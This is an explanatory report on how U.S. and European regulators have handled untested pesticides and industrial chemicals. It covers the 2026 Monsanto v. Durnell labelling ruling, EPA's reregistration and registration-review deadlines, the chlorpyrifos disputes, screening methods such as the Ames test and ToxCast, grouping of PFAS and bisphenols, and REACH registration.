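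On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. FIFRA bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label EPA has approved until EPA approves or orders a change, so the approved label is a federal requirement. A jury verdict that requires a cancer warning adds to that requirement, so FIFRA blocks the claim.

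Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. FIFRA prohibits selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and in Jackson's view Missouri's law imposed the same requirement. FIFRA also provides that registration is no defence to an offence under the Act. Kavanaugh answered that this provision concerns enforcement by EPA, and that EPA does not prosecute companies for using the label it approved.

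The majority makes a good practical point that it is unfair to punish a company for not adding a warning that it could not legally add on its own. But a company can ask EPA to approve a warning, and the ruling removes one of its main reasons to ask. The company must still report new evidence of harm or face civil and criminal penalties.

The ruling also makes it more important for EPA to be right and up to date. The agency must formally review each registration only every 15 years, though it can act sooner. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. EPA reviewed glyphosate again and still disagreed, as do regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union. They disagree partly because the international agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to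 do so at likely doses. But in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's latest decision on glyphosate's health effects, and Monsanto still had to sell Roundup with the label EPA had approved.

People who think a label is wrong can petition EPA and go to court if it refuses. A state can also ban a pesticide, even though it can't require a warning on its label. The decision concerns labels, so it does not directly bar a claim that a company designed a product badly. A separate $7.25 billion class-action settlement of Roundup claims had a judge's preliminary approval and a hearing set for August 19, 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

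## How older pesticides were re-examined under deadlines

Glyphosate went on sale in 1974, ten years before EPA first issued a regulation listing the studies a pesticide needs. Many other pesticides were even older, and their makers had tested them to standards that were no longer enough for a licence. Pesticides therefore had a testing backlog, as industrial chemicals did, but EPA worked through far more of the pesticide backlog.

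### Sixteen slow years

In 1972 Congress ordered EPA to re-examine every pesticide already on sale by October 1976. Congress later extended the deadline by a year, and in 1978 it dropped the deadline and told the agency to finish as quickly as practicable.

Many of the files on the tens of thousands of products lacked important studies. After the Industrial Bio-Test scandal, EPA could not trust some of the studies it did have. The 1978 law let the agency review pesticides by active ingredient instead of by product, and demand missing data from the sellers. By 1988 it had issued Registration Standards for 194 groups of related ingredients. According to EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts* (2011), each standard summarized the available data, called for any missing studies and required label changes. EPA had to wait for those studies before making a final decision.

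EPA had a separate procedure, Special Review, for pesticides it suspected of serious harm. A pesticide qualified if the evidence against it passed a set threshold, for example if it caused tumours in laboratory animals. The manufacturer could try to rebut the evidence, and EPA then weighed the risks and benefits of each use before cancelling, restricting or clearing it. Special Review was meant to deal with the worst pesticides first, but it could be very slow. In December 1977 EPA opened a review of ethylene dibromide, which farmers injected into soil to kill worms. By the time EPA stopped that use with an emergency order in September 1983, the chemical was in groundwater in several states.

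Banning a pesticide could also be expensive for the government. EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* explains that the agency had to reimburse anyone who still held a suspended or cancelled pesticide, up to the cost of the product. A dangerous pesticide would therefore cost EPA more to ban if it was widely used.

### Five phases and a fee

Congress tried and failed to amend the law in 1982 and 1986. The bill that passed in 1988 left out the most controversial subjects, such as groundwater contamination and farmers' liability for it, according to *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989). It sped up the re-examination of pesticides first registered before November 1984, divided the work into five phases, charged companies fees to help pay for it, and limited the government's duty to compensate them.

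| Phase | What had to happen | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EPA lists the ingredients and asks companies whether they want to keep them | October 1989 |
| 2 | Companies reply, commit to the missing studies and pay part of the fee | 1990 |
| 3 | Companies summarize their studies, flag signs of harm and pay the rest | October 1990 |
| 4 | EPA checks the files and orders any studies still missing, due within four years | 1993 |
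| 5 | EPA decides whether each group of ingredients can stay on the market | September 2008 |

The 194 groups with Registration Standards, which included most pesticides used on food, went straight to phase 5. EPA sorted the rest into three lists by level of concern. One of its criteria was the importance of the missing data, so a pesticide could rank higher because nobody had tested it properly. The Work Plan for industrial chemicals tended to rank poorly tested chemicals lower.

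The first four phases took about five years and the last took another fifteen. EPA made its final decision 36 years after Congress first asked for one. Congress had authorized annual fees only through fiscal year 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), so it presumably expected the work to be nearly done by then. A 2003 law set new deadlines of August 2006 for pesticides used on food and October 2008 for the others, according to an earlier edition of EPA's *Pesticide Reregistration Facts*.

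The review covered about 1,150 active ingredients in 613 groups. Companies or EPA withdrew 229 groups in the early years, and EPA issued decisions on the other 384. About 20 of those decisions recorded later voluntary withdrawals. In all, roughly 250 groups (41%) left the market and 364 stayed, many with new restrictions.

Most of the early withdrawals happened because no company would pay for the studies. Suppose an old fungicide earns its maker $200,000 a year and the missing studies would cost $3 million. Recovering that cost would take fifteen years of profits, so the company gives up the registration, and EPA never has to prove that the fungicide is harmful. Under TSCA, the maker of an untested solvent in the same position could keep selling it without doing the studies.

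This shrinks a backlog quickly, but it removes the least profitable pesticides, which may not be the most dangerous. A mild product for a minor crop can leave the market while a hazardous one that sells well stays because its maker can afford the tests. The 229 early withdrawals are therefore poor evidence of how much risk the programme removed.

EPA's decisions on the surviving ingredients also took years to take effect on farms, because the agency still had to approve new labels for each product. By the end of fiscal year 2011, it had finished this step for 246 of the 384 decisions, according to EPA's *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act* (2014). It had finished a larger share, 28 of 31, for the organophosphates, a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system.

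### Ten years for 9,721 limits

The Food Quality Protection Act, the 1996 law that created the stricter standard for food, also required EPA to apply that standard to all 9,721 existing tolerances and exemptions from tolerances. The total was large because a pesticide has a separate tolerance for each food. EPA had to reassess a third of the tolerances and exemptions by August 1999, two-thirds by August 2002 and all of them by August 2006, giving priority to those that seemed to pose the greatest risk to public health.

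In 1997 EPA sorted the tolerances into three groups. The first included those for organophosphates, a related family called carbamates, and probable carcinogens. Organophosphates were a sensible place to start because they block an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals, growers used them on many of the fruits and vegetables that children eat, and EPA already had a lot of data on them. But the first group contained 5,546 tolerances, or 57% of the total, so being in it did not guarantee a quick decision.

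The riskiest pesticides tended to take the longest to re-examine. Organophosphates all harm the body in the same way, so EPA had to assess them together and could not finish reviewing one until it had studied the others. It completed the combined assessment in 2006, the last year of the programme.

By the August 3, 2006 deadline, EPA had decided on 9,637 tolerances, or 99%. Beyond Pesticides (2006), a campaign group, reported that the agency had recommended revoking 3,200 and modifying 1,200, which leaves about 5,200 unchanged. The remaining 84 decisions concerned five pesticides and depended on the combined assessment of carbamates. EPA finished these decisions in September 2007.

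### Why this backlog moved

One reason is that there were fewer pesticides. TSCA began with 62,000 existing chemicals, about 54 for every active ingredient in the pesticide review. But the smaller number can't be the main explanation, because EPA had much the same pesticides to review between 1972 and 1988 and made little progress.

The sellers' duty to supply data also doesn't fully explain how older pesticides came to be re-examined, since EPA had been able to demand studies from sellers since 1978. Deadlines alone don't explain it either. EPA missed the 1976 deadline for pesticides and nearly all the one-year deadlines for the chemicals that the Interagency Testing Committee recommended.

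The 1988 law combined these elements and added fees. Each company had to say by a fixed date whether it would pay for the studies, and it lost the registration if it would not. The fees helped pay EPA's reviewers, and EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) says that fees have historically covered about a third of the pesticide programme. Congress made these changes at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The threat of losing a registration was probably the most important, because it removed companies' incentive to leave a pesticide untested.

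The threat works only if EPA carries it out. In 2013 EPA ordered the manufacturer of DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, to submit several studies, including one on whether it affects the fetal thyroid. The studies were due by 2016, but the manufacturer did not deliver the thyroid study until 2022. EPA concluded from it that DCPA could permanently harm unborn children, and suspended the weedkiller by emergency order in August 2024. Pregnant farm workers would have been better protected if EPA had suspended DCPA in 2016 for the missing data.

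### Did meeting the deadline reduce harm?

Some of the 9,721 decisions were trivial. Wheat bran, an ingredient in some pesticide products, was exempt from any residue limit until EPA revoked the exemption in 2006. The revocation had no obvious safety benefit, but it counted toward the August deadline, as EPA stated in *Inert Ingredient; Revocation of the Wheat Bran Tolerance Exemption*. EPA revoked another eight exemptions partly because they matched no registered use, according to its *Sanitizers with No Food-Contact Uses in Registered Pesticide Products*.

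EPA's *Revoking Pesticide Tolerances* explains that the agency can also revoke a tolerance because a company stopped paying its fees and lost its registration. Such revocations still have some value, since an old tolerance can let importers sell food that contains the residue. But they mean the 3,200 revocations can't be counted as 3,200 dangers removed. EPA's Inspector General complained in 2006 that the agency judged its success mainly by whether it kept to its schedule, when it should have measured the reduction in risk to children.

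Measurements of what children absorb are better evidence, and some exist for chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate first sold in 1965 that became one of the most common insecticides in American homes. In June 2000, four years into the tolerance review, its manufacturers agreed with EPA to end nearly all household uses. Columbia University researchers following mothers and babies in New York City found much less chlorpyrifos in the umbilical-cord blood of babies born after the phase-out began. Putting organophosphates first benefited these families within a few years.

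### Chlorpyrifos on the farm

Ending the farm uses has been much harder. The main dispute is whether doses too small to poison anyone can still damage a child's brain before birth. The Columbia researchers found more developmental problems among the children with the highest exposure. The industry objected that nobody outside the university could check the raw data, and that the study could not establish a safe dose.

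In 2007 NRDC and the Pesticide Action Network petitioned EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance. EPA proposed to do so in 2015, then refused in 2017 under a new administration. In April 2021 a federal appeals court gave the agency 60 days to either revoke the tolerances or modify them and find the modified ones safe. EPA revoked them all that August.

Growers of soybeans, sugar beets and tart cherries objected, as did Gharda, a manufacturer. They pointed out that in 2020 EPA had identified 11 "high-benefit" crop uses that it might keep. EPA (2022) rejected the objections. The benefits were legally irrelevant under the food standard. The growers' better argument was that EPA judges a child's total exposure from food and water, so ending most uses may leave room under the limit for a few others.

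Another appeals court agreed that EPA should have considered this option. The court's ruling took effect on December 28, 2023, and EPA told growers that they could again use chlorpyrifos on every crop with a reinstated tolerance, subject to the label and state law.

In December 2024 EPA proposed to revoke all chlorpyrifos tolerances except those for the 11 crops, which include apples, citrus, soybeans and wheat. EPA expected this to cut use by 70% from historical levels. Agriculture Dive reports that the 11 crops accounted for about 55% of farm use in 2014–2018. If the two figures have a similar baseline, ending use on other crops would cut the total by 45 percentage points, and limiting use on the 11 crops to certain states would cut it by another 25. Manufacturers had already agreed to stop making chlorpyrifos for other crops, so the proposal partly confirms a change already under way.

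EPA planned to issue an interim decision on chlorpyrifos in 2026, nineteen years after the petition. *AAPCO Meeting* (Messina, 2026), a presentation by the head of EPA's pesticide office, lists a lawsuit seeking a deadline for EPA to answer a 2021 petition against 13 other organophosphates.

Chlorpyrifos was near the top of the ranking, but its makers had already supplied extensive data, so the threat of losing the licence over missing studies was little help. On paper, the food standard requires remaining doubt to be resolved in favour of children. But the old tolerance stays in force until EPA makes a decision and defends it in court, so growers and manufacturers had what they wanted while officials were undecided.

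### A review every fifteen years

Scientific knowledge changes after a pesticide passes review, so EPA must now review each one again at least every 15 years. According to EPA's *Registration Review Process*, the agency publishes a work plan, orders any new studies it needs, drafts a risk assessment and proposes a decision. The public can comment during the process.

EPA can then issue an interim decision, which may require new labels. It cannot issue a final decision until it has addressed endangered species and possible effects on hormones. The endangered species work involves two wildlife agencies and can extend the whole process to more than 12 years.

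The first deadline, for 726 groups of pesticides, was October 1, 2022. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reports that the agency had made final decisions on 151 of them and interim decisions on 431, leaving 144 with neither. The agency attributed the delay to extra work on disinfectants during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits and the complexity of the remaining cases. Congress moved the deadline to October 1, 2026, according to EPA (2023).

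The extra time did not help much. With newer pesticides included, 799 reviews were due by October 2026. A year before the deadline, 160 of them still had neither an interim nor a final decision, and 66 did not even have a draft risk assessment. The number of reviews with at least one of these decisions had risen by only 57 in three years. At that pace, about 140 reviews would still have neither at the deadline.

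The law requires final decisions, so the number of late reviews is much higher. In *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (April 2026), the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity put the number of final decisions at roughly 150. That figure may repeat EPA's count from 2022. If it was still accurate, about 650 of the 799 reviews were unfinished.

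Glyphosate's review was among those still open in late September, when EPA announced a partnership with the health department to gather more evidence for the review. Six days later, EPA released its final decision on 4-CPA, which limits root growth in sprouting mung beans. According to Aidala (2026), in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*, the agency had found no risks from 4-CPA. EPA has to finish the easy reviews at some point, but a review of 4-CPA counts as much toward the total completed as a review of glyphosate.

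Interim decisions matter for health because most of those on conventional pesticides require changes. By September 2025, EPA had made interim or final decisions on 394 groups of conventional pesticides and had required measures to reduce risk for 357 of them. Companies had fully carried out those measures for only 77. According to EPA's 2022 figures, 98% of the decisions with measures to protect people called for protective equipment or similar controls, and 20% ended a use. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether workers have the equipment and wear it.

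When EPA misses one of these deadlines, the pesticide stays on sale under its existing label, so the company loses nothing. EPA says it can act on an urgent danger at any stage of a review, as it did with DCPA. But a long review can become a reason to delay other decisions. EWG's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026), a court filing by an environmental group, attributes a seven-year delay in answering one of the group's petitions to EPA's choice to wait for registration review.

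The pesticide office's staff also fell from about 900 in 2005 to 520 in 2026, according to a letter from 30 groups, *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204's 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026). The House farm bill would postpone all the overdue reviews until 2031. The groups accepted that most of the reviews would need more time, but wanted Congress to grant it one year at a time, with more money and staff. In return, EPA would have to finish reviewing at least 100 active ingredients a year, starting with organophosphates, atrazine, paraquat and neonicotinoids.

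Yearly targets with a fixed order would be better than another distant date, since EPA could not meet them by finishing only the easy reviews. But the groups propose that the deadlines return to 2026 if EPA fails, which would put pressure on EPA and none on the companies. Congress could instead let a registration lapse if the company is late with its data, and charge companies higher fees while a review is overdue. Farm bill negotiations were continuing in November 2026, when more than 170 groups asked Democratic leaders to remove provisions that they said would weaken protection from pesticides, according to SEJ's *Groups Urge Dems To Remove Farm Bill Items That Weaken Pesticide Safety* (2026).

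## Faster screening tests and assessment by chemical group

Firm deadlines and more money can't speed up a two-year cancer study, but toxicologists can avoid most such studies in two ways. They can give every chemical a cheap test and save the animal studies for the ones that fail it, or they can assess similar chemicals as a group.

### The Ames test

In the early 1970s Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the Salmonella assay, now usually called the Ames test. It uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. Researchers put them on a plate with very little histidine, add the chemical and count the colonies two days later. Each colony comes from a bacterium that has mutated and can make histidine again. A few bacteria mutate this way without the chemical, so the researchers compare the count with that from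 an untreated plate. They also add an extract of rat liver, because some chemicals become harmful only after the liver alters them.

Ames gave the bacteria to anyone who asked, and by the late 1970s more than 2,000 laboratories had requested them, according to Claxton and colleagues. Commercial laboratories charged about $200 a test, while a rodent cancer study cost $150,000 or more.

The bacterial test measures mutation, but regulators mostly wanted to know whether chemicals cause cancer. Early results suggested that the test predicted this very well. In 1978, *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* reported results for 120 chemicals. The bacterial test was positive for 53 of the 58 carcinogens (91%) and negative for 58 of the 62 other chemicals (94%).

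Later results were worse. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987), by Raymond Tennant and ten co-authors, covered 73 chemicals recently tested in two-year rodent studies. The Ames test matched the rodent results for only about 60 to 70% of them.

The choice of chemicals probably explains much of the difference. In the 1978 study, 49 of the 58 carcinogens came from three chemical classes. Claxton and colleagues list two of these, aromatic amines and polycyclic hydrocarbons, among the classes for which the test predicts cancer best. It does less well with chlorinated organic chemicals, which include many industrial solvents. It can also give different results for carcinogens in the same class. *Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing* describes an early study in which 9 of 18 cancer-causing nitrosamines tested negative.

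Some carcinogens don't cause mutations, and the Ames test isn't designed to find them. Claxton and colleagues wrote in 2010 that there was no reliable way to tell which chemicals that pass the test might still cause cancer.

### Predicting the test by computer

A computer can predict the result of an Ames test before anyone has made the chemical. Some programs apply rules written by chemists, such as a list of molecular fragments that tend to react with DNA. Others use machine learning to find patterns in thousands of past results. Both are forms of structure–activity prediction, which EPA uses to review new industrial chemicals.

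Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences organized a trial of these programs between 2014 and 2017. It used unpublished Ames results for 12,140 chemicals, so the developers had to make their predictions without seeing the answers. Honma (2020) reports in *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* that the programs on average correctly identified 57–58% of the mutagens and 78–84% of the non-mutagens. A typical program therefore missed about 750 of the 1,757 mutagens.

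A simple accuracy score would have hidden this failure. Uesawa (2024) points out in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures* that only 14.5% of the chemicals were mutagens, so a program that labeled every chemical non-mutagenic would have been right 85.5% of the time. Uesawa therefore averaged the percentage of mutagens correctly identified and the percentage of non-mutagens correctly identified. Random guessing would score about 50% on this measure. The best of 109 models from this trial and a second one with 1,589 chemicals scored an estimated 76.9%.

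That estimate assumes the model must judge every chemical. The rules let developers skip some, and models that skipped more tended to score better. A program can sensibly give no answer about an unfamiliar molecule, but regulators most need help with those molecules.

Newer programs have better figures. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains*, from December 2025, reports 91% for both rates. But the program's developers measured this on their own collection of 7,535 chemicals, and programs usually do better on chemicals similar to those they were trained on.

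The Ames test also limits how accurate such a program can appear, because laboratories sometimes get different results for the same chemical. Honma puts the test's reproducibility at 80–85%. Even a program that predicted the test's results perfectly would repeat its mistakes about which chemicals cause cancer.

### ToxCast and Tox21

EPA's ToxCast programme tests for many more kinds of biological activity. Automated equipment exposes cells or isolated proteins to a chemical at a range of concentrations, and instruments record any response. One test might show whether the chemical attaches to the oestrogen receptor, and another whether it switches on a gene that responds to stress. Tox21 is a related programme that EPA runs with other federal health agencies.

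*In Vitro Screening of Environmental Chemicals for Targeted Testing Prioritization* (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2009) describes the first phase of ToxCast, which put 309 chemicals through 467 tests. Most were pesticides, which were useful for checking the method because their makers had already tested them on animals. ToxCast has since covered more than 9,000 chemicals, according to *Prioritizing Pharmaceutical Contaminants in Great Lakes Tributaries Using Risk‐Based Screening Techniques*.

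A chemical that affects cells in a dish may not cause illness in people. To compare the concentration that affects cells with people's actual exposure, scientists estimate the daily dose that would produce the same concentration in the blood. If cells respond to one solvent at the equivalent of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day and people take in 0.001, the ratio is 1,000. A solvent with a ratio of 2 should get priority for further testing.

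The main check on this method is *Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate* (2019), which compared cell-test doses with animal results for 448 chemicals. For 89% of them, the cell-test dose was lower than the dose that harmed animals (Beal, Gagne and colleagues, *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories*, 2021). A regulator who used the cell tests would therefore usually have erred on the side of caution.

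This is encouraging, but 89% is not an accuracy rate, because a method that gave an absurdly low dose for every chemical would score 100% and be useless for ranking them. The exceptions are also worrying, because the roughly 50 chemicals for which the cell tests suggested too high a dose were concentrated among organophosphates and carbamates, which EPA had put in the first group of its tolerance review. One likely reason is that many organophosphates become potent only after the liver has altered them, and most early ToxCast tests had no equivalent of the liver extract in the Ames test.

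Judson and colleagues noted in their 2008 survey of toxicity data that highly volatile or insoluble chemicals may be impractical to test in cells. This is a serious gap for degreasing solvents, which evaporate easily.

Cells in a dish also can't show whether a child will learn more slowly. A brain develops over years under the influence of hormones, some of them from the mother, and a chemical can disturb that process without poisoning any single type of cell. The weedkiller DCPA, for example, threatened unborn children through its effect on thyroid hormones. In 2018, the EU's *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* noted that the corresponding laboratory tests for thyroid effects were not yet available.

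### Why a screening test can rank chemicals but not clear them

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 untested chemicals, of which 500 are harmful. It has a screening test that catches 80% of the harmful chemicals and clears 90% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The test classifies nearly 90% of the chemicals correctly, but only 30% of the ones it flags are harmful. Safe chemicals are so common that even a 10% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

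This result is excellent for ranking, because a flagged chemical is about 26 times as likely to be harmful as a cleared one. At EPA's average prices of $7,600 for a bacterial test and $2.3 million for the rat and mouse cancer studies, screening all 10,000 chemicals and fully testing the 1,350 flagged ones would cost about $3.2 billion, compared with $23 billion for fully testing all 10,000.

But the regulator can't treat the other 8,650 as safe, since 100 of them are harmful. Officially clearing those 100 could be worse than leaving them untested, because companies could show the result to customers.

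Repeating the test would find few of the 100 chemicals it missed, because it would mostly miss them again for the same reason. A second, different test with the same error rates would catch 80 of them if its errors were unrelated to the first test's, though it would also flag another 855 safe chemicals. In practice, similar tests often miss the same chemicals. Tennant and colleagues compared the Ames test with three other genetic tests, and the four tended to give the same results.

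Regulators can also flag every chemical that fails any one of several tests. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* describes a set of three genetic tests that caught 93% of rodent carcinogens but also flagged about 80% of 177 chemicals that did not cause cancer. At those rates, the regulator would miss 35 harmful chemicals but flag 8,065 of the 10,000, so the tests would do little to narrow the list.

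These figures cover only the harm the test is designed to detect. If another 200 of the chemicals damaged the developing brain without causing mutations, an Ames test would probably clear about 180 of them.

### Bisphenol A, PFAS and their replacements

Testing chemicals one at a time also lets manufacturers replace a restricted chemical with a close relative that nobody has tested. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics, can linings and till receipts, mimics oestrogen. When customers began to avoid it, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F and could truthfully call their products "BPA-free". Laboratory studies then showed that both replacements mimic oestrogen too.

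Manufacturers can replace one harmful chemical with another without being cynical, because a chemically similar substance is the most likely to do the same job in the same factory. The features that make it work may also make it harmful.

PFAS have followed a similar course. Their very strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them long-lasting and useful in firefighting foam, waterproof clothing and non-stick coatings. After two of them, PFOA and PFOS, were found in people's blood around the world, companies replaced them in some uses with GenX and PFBS, which are also PFAS. European regulators have since identified both replacements as substances of very high concern (Chirsir, Palm and colleagues, 2024, *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*).

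Chirsir and colleagues argue for assessing such chemicals in groups, partly to prevent these replacements and partly to save time. The clearest precedent is PCBs, a group of 209 chemicals that Congress phased out together in 1976. Judging them separately would have taken more than a century at the two evaluations a year that EPA has averaged since 2016. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, likewise covers more than 100 substances.

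Assessing a group also makes it easier to add up exposures, since people who absorb one PFAS usually absorb several, and it helps when data are missing. Chirsir and colleagues cite an analysis of 13,405 chemicals registered in Europe, which found that 259 met proposed criteria for chemicals that persist and spread easily in water. Gaps in the data mean the true number could be as high as 3,677.

The difficulty is deciding which chemicals belong in a group. EU law allows regulators to group chemicals that share a reactive part of the molecule, that come from or break down into similar substances, or whose potency changes in a regular pattern across the group. PCBs meet all three criteria, but PFAS are much more varied. PFBS takes weeks to leave the human body, while PFOS takes years, and one broad definition of PFAS even includes the antidepressant fluoxetine.

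The objection that chemicals within a group differ is a good one. A ban on the whole group could remove harmless and useful products, and some users might switch to something worse outside the group. The tested chemicals may also be a poor guide to the rest, because scientists tend to start with the ones they most suspect of being harmful.

This objection doesn't justify treating untested members of a group as safe. In *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a consensus statement by more than 40 researchers and advocates, Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues (2023) argue that a chemical without data may still be hazardous, and that producers should pay to produce the missing data.

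A regulator could restrict the whole group and exempt any member whose maker shows that it is safe. Using the earlier figures, a harmful chemical does $100 million in damage and restricting any chemical costs $25 million, so restricting an untested member is worthwhile if it has more than a one in four chance of being harmful. A close relative of PFOS probably exceeds that threshold but a distant one probably doesn't, so narrower groups would be easier to defend than one rule for all PFAS.

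Cheap screening tests can help define chemical groups. *A Comparison of In Vitro Points of Departure with Human Blood Levels* tested about 150 PFAS in eight sets of cell tests and estimated the lowest concentration at which each had an effect. A regulator could use such results to decide which members of the group to test in animals first. The same approach would have suited bisphenols S and F, because ToxCast is particularly good at detecting chemicals that mimic oestrogen.

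### What regulators accept

Regulators call tests and predictions that don't use live animals "new approach methodologies". In *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, Stucki, Barton-Maclaren and colleagues (2022) point out that for many of these methods, only their use in official decisions is new.

Computer prediction has gained the most regulatory acceptance for impurities in medicines. An international guideline adopted in 2014 allows it in place of an Ames test, provided the company uses two programs, one based on expert rules and one on statistics or machine learning. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, from December 2025, notes that companies often can't isolate enough of an impurity to test it. Japan was more cautious with industrial chemicals. According to Honma, its expert committee in 2020 received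 the predictions only for reference.

Cell tests have replaced some animal tests in the United States. *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation* describes a model that combines 18 automated tests to predict whether a chemical will mimic or block oestrogen. By 2018 EPA was accepting the model's results for 1,812 chemicals in place of three older tests, one of which measures growth of the womb in rodents. EPA also has an interim policy that accepts non-animal tests for skin allergies. Substitute tests are easier to check for these effects because the effects are narrow and well understood.

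For broader judgments, regulators mostly use cell tests to decide which chemicals to examine next. Health Canada's *Science approach document* proposes comparing ToxCast doses with exposure to set priorities and make initial assessments. Health Canada first checked this approach on 46 chemicals it had already assessed. This is a sensible use of the method because a chemical ranked low can still move up if new evidence appears.

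Machine-learning models are also beginning to predict effects in whole animals. *Multimodal Cross‐Attentive Graph‐Based Framework for Predicting In Vivo Endocrine Disruptors*, published in February 2026, checks one such model against published results for 18 chemicals that might affect male hormones and 26 that might affect oestrogen. These samples are too small to measure the model's accuracy precisely. Even if it classified all 18 chemicals correctly, its true error rate could still be about 15%.

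The 2016 reform of TSCA requires EPA to reduce tests on vertebrate animals where it can, which gives the agency a legal as well as a practical reason to develop substitutes. But in July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which included the centre that runs ToxCast. EPA had already said it would move some of its scientists to the office that reviews chemicals and pesticides. These changes may shorten the queue for reviews for a while, but they could also leave fewer people to find out which chemicals the faster tests miss.

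## How Europe and Canada dealt with their untested chemicals

Even a cheap test produces no data unless someone is required to run it. In December 2006 the European Union gave companies that duty in a law called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Three months earlier, Canadian government scientists had finished sorting all of the roughly 23,000 existing substances on a national list and had picked about 4,300 for closer study.

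### No data, no market

Europe, like the United States, had a backlog of untested chemicals. Its inventory of chemicals on the market in 1981 had just over 100,000 entries, and most had little or no safety data. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* (Rudén and Hansson, 2009) describes this lack of data as a major justification for REACH.

The law's central rule, Article 5, is headed "No data, no market" (reachonline.eu, *TITLE-II*). A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Unlike TSCA, REACH applies this rule to old chemicals as well as new ones. The data a company must provide depend on its tonnage, and each higher tonnage level adds requirements to those of the level below. The table shows the main requirements as Rudén and Hansson described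 them in 2009.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Deadline for existing substances | Data added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | May 2018 | Physical properties; for some substances, also single-dose toxicity, skin allergy, a bacterial mutation test, and harm to algae and water fleas |
| 10–100 | May 2018 | Skin and eye irritation, toxicity to fish, more mutation tests; a 28-day animal study and a reproductive screening test unless waived |
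| 100–1,000 | May 2013 | A 90-day animal study, harm to the fetus, fertility over two generations, long-term harm to fish |
| 1,000 or more | November 2010 | Bird reproduction, more long-term wildlife studies, sometimes a cancer study |

Suppose a company sells 60 tonnes of a degreasing solvent a year in Europe. It must provide a bacterial mutation test and irritation tests, and must either run the 28-day study or justify leaving it out. It does not have to provide a cancer study. Rudén and Hansson point out that the data required below 1,000 tonnes a year are not enough to classify a chemical as a carcinogen.

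Tonnage therefore largely determined how soon a company had to file and how much it had to test. Every company knows its own tonnage, so regulators could set the order without first collecting toxicity data. But tonnage doesn't indicate how hazardous a substance is. Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) partly corrected for this by applying the 2010 deadline to some smaller-volume substances as well: known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants from one tonne, and substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes. Companies still had until 2018 to file for a dangerous low-volume chemical if nobody had tested it.

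Europe's minimum requirements also don't cover every chemical. Most polymers are exempt, and the tonnage thresholds apply to each company separately. If five companies each make 0.9 tonnes of a dye, Europeans are exposed to 4.5 tonnes of it, but none of the companies has to register it.

In the lowest tonnage band, a company must run toxicity tests on an existing substance only if predictions or other evidence suggest a serious hazard, or a lesser hazard in a substance with widespread uses. Otherwise it need only report physical properties such as boiling point. Rudén and Hansson warned that, depending on how officials applied these criteria, companies might end up testing all of these substances or none. REACH therefore still relies on ranking to decide which low-volume substances to test, and the ranking depends partly on computer predictions, which often missed mutagens in the Japanese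 trial. Rudén and Hansson wanted the data requirements at one tonne to be similar to the existing ones at ten.

### What the files contained

In 2008 companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances to qualify for the later registration deadlines. Pre-registration didn't commit them to anything, so the list was as poor a guide to the chemicals in use as the TSCA Inventory. By the last deadline companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* These covered only about 21,500 different substances, since several companies often register the same one.

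Even so, REACH's total of 21,500 is far higher than EPA's. In almost forty years, EPA had used its legal powers to require tests of roughly 200 to 250 chemicals. The comparison overstates the difference, because many European files reuse old studies or fill gaps with arguments instead of tests. But the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

Critics object that poor registration files are accepted as data. When a company registers a chemical, ECHA checks only that each required entry contains a study or a reason for omitting it, not whether the study is sound or the reason is good. The law originally required ECHA to examine 5% of the files later, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. By the end of 2025, the agency had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

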